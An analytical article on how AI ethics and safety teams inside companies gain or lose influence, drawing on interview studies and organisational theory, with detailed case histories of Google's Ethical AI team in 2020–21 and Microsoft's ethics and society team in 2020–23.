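# Dismissals and closures of AI ethics and safety teams, and what they show about the power of internal advocates

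## What internal leverage is and what a dismissal can show about it

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ people to work out how a product or model might do harm and to press for changes before it does. Some of them work on AI ethics, which covers matters such as discrimination and privacy. Others work on AI safety, which covers the misuse of powerful models and the possibility that a very capable system will act against its makers' intentions. From the late 2010s, as public trust in the industry fell, many large technology companies set up such teams and published lists of principles. Critics responded with the term "ethics washing", meaning ethics work that a company funds mainly to look good. Between 2020 and 2026, several of the best-known teams lost their leaders or closed, among them Google's Ethical AI team and OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control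 AI systems more capable than people. These events have added to a long argument about whether employees can restrain the company they work for.

An internal advocate is an employee who presses for ethics or safety inside the company, whether as part of the job or by choice. Internal leverage is the ability of people inside a company to change what it does against the wishes of those who would otherwise decide.

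The last part of that definition rules out much useful work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and heard that product teams were mostly agreeable. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Kate, rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offers to help them make a better product. This is persuasion, and it works when the engineers come to want the change themselves. Kate would need leverage if the change delayed a launch and the manager in charge refused it.

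### Where leverage comes from

In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), the sociologist David Mechanic examined how people low in a hierarchy get their way, using secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates as examples. He traced their power to their access to and control over people, information and "instrumentalities", roughly the equipment and resources an organisation runs on. It also depended on how hard they were to replace. Ethics and safety specialists can draw on formal rules, outsiders and the law as well.

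The plainest source of internal leverage is formal authority, meaning a veto or a rule that a product cannot ship until a named person has signed. Most ethics workers do not have it. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. They found that a fixed release process with an ethics step gave these workers more bargaining power but left the decision with the product team. An applied scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but it required only a review, not approval.

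Resources are the people, money and compute that a team controls. Compute is the processing capacity a company uses to train and study its AI models, and the company rations it among its teams. A team with its own engineers can build a fix and hand it over instead of asking for someone else's time. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had a sympathetic executive who gave them money and headcount, which let them take on expensive work such as building new datasets.

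Information is another source of leverage. A researcher with a good measurement of how much worse a system performs for one group of users has evidence that managers will find hard to ignore. Product teams can also withhold information. In one case they did not give the ethics staff test access that matched what customers would get, so a practitioner wrote scripts to scrape the company's own product from outside. A product manager who depended on another team complained that some release dates were kept secret, which made it hard to raise problems in time.

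Reputation matters because it makes a person difficult to replace. A scientist well known in her field attracts recruits, lends the company credibility and makes news if she leaves. A company has little to fear from a departure if it can hand some of the work to a volunteer. In one case from the interviews, a company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked a colleague to continue some of her work unpaid.

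Outside allies include journalists, regulators, academics, customers and anyone else who can make a refusal damaging to the company. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they gained unusual control over products during public relations crises, elections and periods of unrest, when their employers worried more about what might go wrong. One said that in a crisis they could be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Some used these periods to extend their fixes to other products.

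Law can give internal advocates leverage by restricting what the company does or by banning retaliation against employees who speak up. Legal requirements on the company are the strongest leverage that ethics workers describe. According to one of them, a single lawyer who calls a change a regulatory requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Protection from retaliation mattered to Dave, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. He had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, and he left when he realised that if a launch went wrong he would have to be the whistleblower, with no protections in place. Neither kind of law helps when the harm is lawful. A statute that protects people who report crimes, for example, does not protect an employee who objects to a legal product.

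Management grants some of these things and can take them back, including sign-off rights, budget and access to company systems. Working relationships are nearly as fragile. Ethics staff with little authority depend on knowing whom to ask, and Ali and colleagues found that constant reorganisations broke those ties; one intern had three bosses in three months. Reputation, outside allies and legal protection come from elsewhere, and a manager cannot take them away. When a conflict ends in a firing, the company withdraws everything it granted, and the advocate keeps only what she has from outside. One ethics worker told Ahlawat and colleagues that their teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight."

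### Exit and voice

An employee who loses the argument can still leave, or stay and keep objecting. The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what people do when a firm, association or state they depend on gets worse. They can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or complain and try to fix the problem, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his terms, is what keeps some people inside and complaining when they could leave.

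Hirschman argued that the threat of exit can strengthen voice, since people take a complaint more seriously when they know the speaker may leave. He also saw that exit can weaken voice, because when leaving is easy, the people who care most leave early and the pressure inside drops. *Taking Voice Seriously*, by the political scientist Schoppa, recalls Hirschman's example of public schools, where officials may welcome getting fewer complaints when unhappy parents move their children to private schools. A product manager might feel the same about a departing ethics researcher.

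The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had treated two choices, whether to leave and whether to speak, as one. The distinction fits technology companies, where an employee who resigns and publishes an open letter does both, and one who stays and keeps her disagreement to herself does neither.

Later theorists turned the argument into a formal game. In the version by Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), as Schoppa sets it out, a government tries to take something from a citizen, for instance through a higher tax. The citizen can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives way only if it values keeping the citizen more than the tax and the citizen would lose less by leaving than by paying. They illustrate this with the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Governments, including Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested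 capital low without the family having to protest, because it could take its capital abroad.

The game concerns governments and citizens, so applying it to employers is an analogy, but a helpful one. A company will yield to an objecting employee if losing her would hurt it more than yielding, and if leaving would be less bad for her than losing the dispute. A well-known AI researcher can often meet the second condition, because other laboratories would hire her. It is much less certain that the company would miss her enough to yield. If her managers see her mainly as an obstacle, they may welcome her threat to leave.

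Schoppa thinks that models of this type leave out the most important part of politics because they begin after people have already organised. He argues that people with no way out have the strongest reason to organise. On his account, leaders respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is difficult but possible. Employees with unvested shares, or with a visa that depends on the job, may be in that middle position, where leaving is too hard to threaten lightly but still possible, so the angriest leave one at a time.

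Unlike the government in the game, an employer can also force the other side out. Doing so shows that the employer expects losing the advocate to do it less harm than giving in or listening to further objections, though it may be wrong.

### Four events that headlines run together

A *dismissal* is the firing of a particular person. The team may carry on under someone else, and the company's stated reason usually concerns the person's conduct, such as a breach of policy. The best-known example is Google's Ethical AI team, which lost both its leaders in 2020–21. Because a dismissal singles out one person, it is the best evidence of how far that person's reputation and allies could protect them.

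In a *layoff that removes a team*, everyone in the unit loses their job, usually during wider cuts and for reasons of cost. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had lost their jobs before the study began or lost them after their interviews, and others worried that companies short of money would treat ethics work as optional. Outsiders can learn more from such a layoff when the cuts elsewhere are small. A company that cuts a tenth of its workforce and its whole ethics team has shown that it ranks that team below most others, but the team's closure is much weaker evidence of this if the company also cuts half of every other department.

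An *absorption* ends a central team but keeps its members as embedded staff, specialists who work inside product or research groups. Managers often defend this as an improvement, and they may be right. The workers in the study by Ali and colleagues had their best experiences when product teams came to them at the design stage, and a specialist who sits with the engineers hears about a design early. But she now answers to a manager whose launch she may want to delay, and the specialists no longer share a boss who can take their case to an executive.

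The remaining event is a *dissolution after the leaders resign*, which is how OpenAI's superalignment team ended in 2024. The resignations may show that the leaders had given up on influencing the company from inside, if that is the reason they give. The closure shows that the company preferred to end the unit rather than find new leaders for it, though the company can truthfully say that it fired nobody.

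### What can be inferred from a visible failure

When managers and advocates agree, an observer cannot tell whether the advocates have any leverage. A company may add a safeguard because its ethics team could have insisted, or because its managers wanted the safeguard anyway. A dismissal separates the two explanations, because managers have refused the advocate and taken back the job and authority they had granted. An observer can then see whether the advocate had any other leverage by checking whether colleagues, reporters or a court made the company reverse its decision, whether the decision harmed the company, and whether the company later did what the advocate had asked.

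Dismissals are a biased test of internal leverage because some advocates have so little that nobody needs to fire them. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team and saw no need to, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company and his own division for racial bias in their algorithms. Such a team can go on for years without making news. An advocate whom the company bothers to remove has at least become inconvenient, so a list of famous dismissals leaves out many of the weakest advocates.

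It leaves out successes as well. In one negotiation that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team kept the disputed feature because it was a selling point, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Outsiders would have seen only that the product launched. Even the people involved can seldom prove what they prevented, since a harm that never happened can't be measured. Confidentiality hides information too. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. And an advocate whom the company fears losing may, like the Wallenbergs, get her way without openly pressing her case.

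The motive for a dismissal is also hard to establish. The company cites misconduct or cost, the advocate alleges retaliation, and most of the documents that could settle the matter are private. Both accounts can be true, as when a company that needs to cut costs starts with the team that has annoyed its executives. It helps a little to know whether the firing came soon after a particular objection, and whether the company punished other people who did the same thing.

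We also cannot observe what would have happened if the team had stayed. A scandal after a closure does not prove that the team would have stopped it. Several participants who worked on generative AI told Ahlawat and colleagues that some problems that dominated the news after a release had been known inside the company beforehand, and that fixing them had not been a priority. The harm occurred even though ethics staff were in place. A quiet year after a closure is equally poor evidence that the team had been useless.

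These limits make single episodes hard to read, and comparison between them more valuable. Five questions allow it:

1. *What did the advocate or team ask for?* Permission to publish a paper is a smaller request than a delay to a flagship product, and a refusal of the smaller one is more telling.
2. *What power stood behind the request?* This means the sources described above, and in particular which of them management could withdraw.
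3. *What did the company do?* It may have dismissed, laid off, absorbed or dissolved, and it may also have granted part of the request.
4. *What reason did it give?* The answer belongs next to the advocate's own account and whatever independent evidence exists.
5. *What replaced the person or team?* A successor with the same budget and the same right to object means that the function outlived the people. If the specialists now sit in product groups, the thing to find out is whether any of them can still stop a launch.

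## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21

Google's Ethical AI team was part of Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. It had about a dozen members and, by 2020, was unusually well known for a team of its size. Between December 2020 and February 2021, Google parted with both of the team's leaders, who dispute the reasons it gave.

Margaret Mitchell founded the team in late 2017. At Microsoft she had trained software to describe pictures in words, and noticed it might call a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full-time. Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Gebru was already known for a study with Joy Buolamwini, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showing that commercial services for detecting the gender of a face were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate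 on Black women. Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Google Brain researcher whom they came to regard as an ally.

### What the team controlled

The team's main job was research, and it had no authority over what Google launched. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how it influenced products, nearly always by persuasion. When members noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, defaulted to "he" for an engineer, one of them spoke privately to an engineer on the project. After more conversations, the product team stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. Product groups did not regularly set aside engineers for this work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself. In 2019 she, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, a standard form on which developers record where an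 algorithm works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted it.

One of the team's successes cost Google money. Microsoft and Amazon sold face recognition that customers could use for almost anything, including policing. With the team's help, Google launched a service that recognised only public figures, and sold it only to media companies it had vetted. It is hard to tell how much credit the team deserves for this decision, because managers had their own reasons for caution. In 2018 Google staff had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and the company had responded by letting the contract lapse and publishing seven AI principles.

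The team also did not control its own publications. Google reviews its researchers' papers before they go to outside conferences or journals, and work on discrimination made managers nervous from the start. Internal deliberation delayed the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months. Mitchell's first paper at Google was about detecting smiles equally well across races and genders. She chose the subject partly because people like smiles, but she still had to go through rounds of meetings with lawyers.

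Gebru also had disputes with management that were not about AI, so by the autumn of 2020 some managers had reasons to find her difficult that were unrelated to the paper she was about to write. Two months after she arrived, she joined the walkout over Google's treatment of women. She then posted a list of problems she had seen to an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies, and had to discuss them with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, and a human resources representative. Later, she and another woman warned Dean that a male colleague had previously been accused of sexual harassment. The man's lawyers accused both women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own lawyers. They did, and their lawyers told Google that it had a duty to represent its employees. The women heard no more about it. Google has said that it began investigating the man as soon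 as it received reports about him. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm".

### The paper

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Google began using one, called BERT, in its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention in June 2020. In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Nobody had invited their team, although two of Google's other responsible-AI teams attended. That month Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two decided to write a paper about the risks. Five of its seven authors worked at Google.

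*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier findings, without reporting new experiments, and asks whether language models have grown too big. It begins with environmental harm. An earlier study had estimated that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The paper asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the effects of warming when nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

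The second concern in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is the training text. Even a very large dataset can be unrepresentative, because some people write far more of the web than others, and the usual ways of collecting and filtering text widen the gap. The developers of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, gathered text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men, and about two-thirds were under 30. Another dataset leaves out any page containing one of roughly 400 words, most of them to do with sex, which also removes pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Datasets this large are also too big to document afterwards. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as they can document.

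"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that large language models were drawing research effort away from better goals. It attributes their high scores on tests of language understanding to exploiting patterns in the wording, since text alone gives a program no access to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they assume that fluent language comes from somebody who means something by it. The "stochastic parrot" of the title strings words together according to probability, without reference to what they mean. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

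An academic who read the submitted version of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" found it "middle of the road", and Mitchell expected people to find it boring. Its recommendations included weighing environmental and financial costs first and imagining how a project might fail before starting it. But it also asked whether the field needed ever larger models, and it named BERT, which Google was using in its most profitable product, more than a dozen times.

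### Approval, reversal and exit

Gebru was open about the project. In October she told Dean about it, and he replied that it was not his area but that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal review panel, who asked for a copy. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later. The approval came through Bengio, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that helps people with concerns about AI companies. The authors then sent the paper to a conference on fairness and technology.

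In the second half of November, an unexplained meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it began. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president and Bengio's manager, told her that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable. Gebru had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw it or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it aloud to Gebru but not send it to her. By Gebru's account and her notes from the time, it proposed no specific edits. It criticized the paper for treating some topics casually and being too bleak, and claimed that Google had designed all its uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply that asked how to revise the paper.

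On Monday 30 November, Kacholia wrote again, asking only for confirmation that the paper would be withdrawn or the Google employees' names removed. Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to hand over her team.

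Gebru sent the second email to Brain Women and Allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge suffered any consequences for ignoring them, and she described the treatment of her paper as silencing. Her message was that speaking up inside the company did not work, and she suggested seeking outside pressure instead, for example from the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had started to make technology companies publish diversity figures.

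On the evening of 2 December, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Gebru then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google could not meet her conditions, and that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed because parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google has always said that Gebru resigned. In tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she said that she had set conditions, promised to discuss them after her holiday, and offered to work on a leaving date if Google refused them. CNN's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team* notes that she later clarified that nobody had explicitly told her she was fired. Vice adds that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats an employee as fired if the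 employer ends the job immediately after she has announced a later leaving date. Gebru had not yet named one. She had offered to leave if her conditions were refused, and no employer has to accept such conditions. But Google chose the day and justified it by her conduct, so it is reasonable to call this a dismissal.

### Two accounts of the review

Dean gave the company's explanation in an email to research staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, but had received this one only a day before the conference deadline, and that someone had then approved it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He said a team drawn from several departments later reviewed the paper and found that it fell short of Google's standard, because it discussed the energy that large models consume but ignored later research on making them more efficient, and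 raised the problem of bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it.

Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 walkout, disputed the first charge against Gebru using internal review data. It said that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41 percent came after it. The group opposed Gebru's dismissal, and outsiders cannot inspect the data. If the count is right, researchers routinely broke Google's two-week rule, and managers could choose when to enforce it.

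The dates weaken Dean's argument more than the count does. If Gebru's paper cleared review on 8 October, Google's objections reached her about six weeks later. Short notice explains why reviewers had not finished before the authors submitted the paper, but not why the authors could not revise it once the review was done, which is how most complaints about missing citations are resolved.

The charge of weak scholarship is also poorly supported. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* describes an early draft with 128 references. The draft mentioned several efforts to reduce the size and cost of models and to measure their bias, and argued that these were not enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that the company had checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures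 but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean repeated his complaint about the section on energy use so often that some colleagues joked about it, according to Simonite.

The real reason for the order remains uncertain, as does who first wanted the paper stopped. Many of Gebru's supporters thought the motive was commercial. Google's search business took in $26.3 billion in a single quarter of 2020, and an employee familiar with research review told Simonite that papers met more resistance the closer they came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf dispute with the responsible-AI teams that worked more closely with product groups. A case that did not involve Gebru provides some evidence for the commercial explanation. After her exit, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company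 lawyers had altered a paper on language models so that it played down the problems it reported and no longer mentioned Google's own technology.

Gebru's history with management may explain why she got so little chance to negotiate. Other Google researchers said that sensitive papers often drew objections before release and that authors could usually work through them. Google said it told her so little because managers feared she would spread their comments around the company. Her conduct that week may explain why Google dismissed her so quickly, but it can't explain the order to withdraw the paper, which started the dispute and came before either of her emails.

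### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, criticised Google publicly in the weeks that followed. She also wrote a script to search her company email for notes she had kept about incidents she considered discriminatory, because she believed the same attitudes lay behind Gebru's exit. On 20 January 2021 Google said that this had set off an internal security system and that it had suspended her. Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) quotes the company as saying that it was investigating "as part of standard procedures". The new Alphabet Workers Union, of which Mitchell was a member, said it was concerned that the suspension was retaliation.

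Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. It said a review had found several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell told CNN that she had not heard most of these allegations before. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

Both sides' accounts could be true. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reports the company's claim that software had detected large transfers of data and cut off Mitchell's access automatically. If so, nobody singled her out at that stage. Managers decided to fire her a month later, while she was embarrassing them in public. Google has not published how it handled similar breaches by other employees, so outsiders cannot tell whether her criticism made the difference.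 Her case shows that gathering evidence can expose an advocate to dismissal, because the proof of a complaint is on the employer's systems and collecting it can break the employer's rules. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 also centred on confidential information.

### What the protest obtained

The open letter supporting Gebru had more than 1,400 signatures on the second morning, nearly 600 of them from Google employees, according to Kahn (2020) in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. AIWI puts the final total at about 7,000, with some 2,700 from inside the company. The signatories asked the managers responsible to explain their decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and asked Google Research to commit to academic freedom. Campaign groups including Amnesty Tech and Global Witness issued a joint statement, and students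 in the group No Tech For Tyrants organised a recruiting boycott.

On 16 December the remaining members of the team sent their own demands to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who had already promised to review the affair. Nine Democratic members of Congress, including Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to him the same day. They asked how he planned to review the firing and what the company's policies on publishing research were, according to The Business Standard's *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*. Some Democratic senators later cited Gebru's case when they urged Google to commission a racial equity audit, as The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit* reports. The letters from members of Congress made the dispute more embarrassing but did not oblige Google to change anything.

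Dean announced the results of the internal review on 19 February, hours before Mitchell tweeted that Google had fired her. He wrote that the company should have handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity". The table compares what people had asked for with what Google did.

| Request | Who made it | What Google did by mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring Gebru back, at a higher level | The Ethical AI team | Refused |
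| Remove Kacholia from the team's reporting line | The Ethical AI team | Moved the team under Croak, who reported to Dean |
| Explain the decision on the paper | The open letter | Repeated Dean's objections; who had started the process stayed unclear |
| Guarantee academic freedom and clear rules for research review | The open letter and the team | Promised clearer rules for "sensitive" research, with more input from lawyers and product teams |
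| Make leaders answerable for diversity | Gebru's email to the internal list | Added diversity to the performance reviews of vice presidents and above |

The company also assigned human resources staff to review "sensitive" departures and promised to more than double its employee retention staff. Gebru tweeted that Google was now planning some of the things she had "presumably got fired asking for". She had a point on diversity. Google also removed Kacholia from the team's reporting line, as the team had demanded, whether or not it meant this as a concession.

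Slashdot's *Google Pledges Changes To Research Oversight After Internal Revolt* excerpts a Reuters report on a staff meeting where executives promised new review procedures before July and said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk. Researchers would know the rules better, but a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from legal experts and product teams, some of whom might have commercial reasons to object. Gebru had asked to know who was judging a paper, but the new rules gave more people a say in it. In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal took up her idea by calling on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how.

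Several people left Google or cut ties with it in protest. David Baker, a director, quit after 16 years over Gebru's treatment. Bengio, the manager who had most often taken the team's side, left after 14 years and joined Apple. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Dean admitted in May that the company had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. That month Google announced that language models would play a bigger part in search and in its voice assistant.

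Gebru and Mitchell had little legal protection. On the day Gebru lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on workplace organising, accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who had helped to organise protests (Fortune, 2020). But a researcher whose employer blocks a lawful paper has no obvious regulator to turn to. AIWI knows of no legal support that Gebru received. Two weeks after Mitchell's firing, a group of Google employees asked Congress for stronger protection for AI researchers who speak out, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*.

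### What became of the team and the paper

Google kept the Ethical AI team. On 18 February 2021 it put the team and nine others working on ethics, fairness and accessibility into a new centre for responsible AI under Croak, who had asked to read the paper a few months earlier. Google said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI, planned to hire more, and regarded Gebru and Mitchell's group as a small part of the whole. That was a fair point about headcount, but the other teams had been more closely tied to business priorities, and the Ethical AI team's value to outsiders lay in its independence. A person who had changed products on Gebru and Mitchell's advice told Simonite that the most critical voices had been the most useful.

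In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory. In April 2024 Pichai told staff that the merged laboratory would absorb the responsible-AI teams in Google Research, including the centre, to bring them closer to the people building the models. In February 2025 Google rewrote the AI principles it had adopted after the Maven protests and dropped its list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The company still employs people to study the harms of its systems, but it has withdrawn one of the few written commitments that an internal advocate could have quoted to a manager.

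The paper appeared in March 2021 at the conference to which the authors had first sent it. Three of the Google authors are missing from the title page, and according to a note at the end, their employer ordered some of the seven authors to remove their names. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2022) credits all seven in her slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The dispute brought the paper far more readers than it would otherwise have had, and its title became a common term for the limits of language models. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with more than $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

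### What the case tests

Few advocates inside technology companies have had as strong a reputation and as much outside support as Gebru and Mitchell. Neither had any authority over the review process, so their case is close to a test of what reputation and allies can achieve on their own.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper, one of the two things Kacholia had demanded, in return for an account of the review and better rules for the next one. This was a small request, since she was not asking Google to delay a product or retrain a model. Google would have lost very little by agreeing, but managers would have had to explain themselves to a researcher in future, and they chose to lose her instead.

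Gebru's threat to leave did not make her managers give way. She was able to leave because she had other job offers, and she soon had her own institute. But some of them were probably relieved to see her go, and her offer to leave let Google end the dispute and describe her departure as her own decision.

Gebru's reputation had its effect mainly after she was dismissed. It brought the signatures, the questions from Congress and the apologies, and probably had a good deal to do with the changes on diversity and departures. Google accepted the damage to its standing and did not reverse either dismissal. Outside allies could make firing an advocate more damaging for the company, but they learned of the conflict too late to affect the decision, because it had taken place almost entirely in private meetings and emails until 2 December. Gebru's one public hint before then was a tweet about censorship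 and intimidation.

The case may partly show how long a company will tolerate an employee who quarrels with her managers and tells colleagues to abandon official programmes. Google had approved dozens of the team's papers, and a less combative author might have got this one through with a few more citations. A single dispute can't show that Google suppressed ethics research as a rule. But Mitchell had tried a conciliatory approach, at one point telling executives that publishing the paper would strengthen the case that the company could police itself. Similar persuasion had worked on Smart Reply, but it failed this time.

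When Gebru worked at Microsoft, her study of face-analysis services embarrassed the company, and she had given her bosses little warning. A product manager asked her some questions, and the research laboratory then put the *New York Times* story about the study on its home page. She had no more formal authority there than at Google, but she was protected by Microsoft's practice of keeping its research division fairly separate from the business, so that product managers did not decide what researchers published. The comparison is imperfect, since face analysis mattered much less to Microsoft than search did to Google, and she had not spent two years arguing with her managers at Microsoft. Still, it suggests that a researcher's freedom to publish depends heavily on whether the people who sell the product have a say in the review. At Google they had a say in 2020, and the changes of 2021 gave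 them more.

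## Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2020–23

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023. The team, part of the company's AI organisation, had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Its members were little known outside the company, unlike the two famous researchers who lost their jobs at Google, where their team continued without them. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules on AI, and later reported that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown. The case helps show what happens when a company keeps the rules but closes the team that helped designers apply them.

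### Two jobs

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018, including fairness, transparency and accountability. These were too general to show engineers what to build, so since 2019 the Office of Responsible AI has turned them into company policy, mainly through the Responsible AI Standard, an internal manual for building AI systems. The office also reviews proposed uses of AI that could seriously affect people's lives. Natasha Crampton, who runs the office, describes this arrangement in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She reports to Brad Smith, the company's president, who chairs a Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer.

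The ethics and society team worked closer to the product than Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI did. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member said people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team's job was to show them, and to "create rules in areas where there were none." It employed engineers, designers, user researchers, psychologists and philosophers.

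Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, an article by the team's leader, describes three of the team's methods. One is Judgment Call, a card game for people developing a product. According to Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, players choose a product and list the people it affects, including those it affects indirectly or leaves out. They then draw cards for a stakeholder, a rating and an ethical principle, and write a review of the product as that person. For example, a player might have to write as a visiting relative who gives a smart door lock a poor rating on privacy. The leader thought that many people instinctively avoid conflict, and that a game makes awkward points easier to raise.

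Harms Modeling borrows from threat modelling, in which security engineers map how an attacker could get into a system. A product team considers four kinds of harm: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and damage to democratic and social structures. It then judges how severe, widespread, likely and frequent each would be. The remaining method, Community Jury, brings the product's engineers and designers together with people whom the product will affect. In a session of at least an hour and a half with a neutral moderator, the jurors question the experts and work out changes with them.

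These exercises change what designers notice, but they don't oblige anyone to delay a launch or drop a feature. The World Economic Forum's case study of Microsoft, *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), credited the tools with helping product teams empathise with people under-represented in the industry. It also recommended that companies judge employees' performance against their ethical principles. Without a measure like that, the team depended on product managers' goodwill.

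### From thirty people to none

The reorganisation of October 2022 left the team with about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained it to staff in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the pressure from Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very very high", so much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

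Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to hurry. By March 2023 it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI. When it relaunched its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would add $2 billion a year in revenue.

One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. The employee accepted that there were business issues, but said the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. Montgomery replied, "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will." He said the pressures would stay the same and the employee did not have the view he had. When staff questioned him further, he denied that the team was going away. He said it was "evolving", and its central hub was handing over its abilities and responsibilities to the individual product teams.

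Outsiders rarely hear an internal advocate lose an argument. Montgomery cited pressure from above and did not say the employee was wrong about the harm, so the employee had nobody in the meeting to persuade. An appeal would have had to go to Nadella or Scott. Scott was one of the executives pressing for speed, and by the following spring, if not before, he also co-chaired the responsible AI council, which was meant to check that pressure.

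Most members of the team moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed said there were too few of them to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery called them to an online meeting for a "business critical update" and told them Microsoft was closing the team. The closure was part of the 10,000 layoffs the company had announced in January. In the terms of the opening section, the case was an absorption followed by a small layoff.

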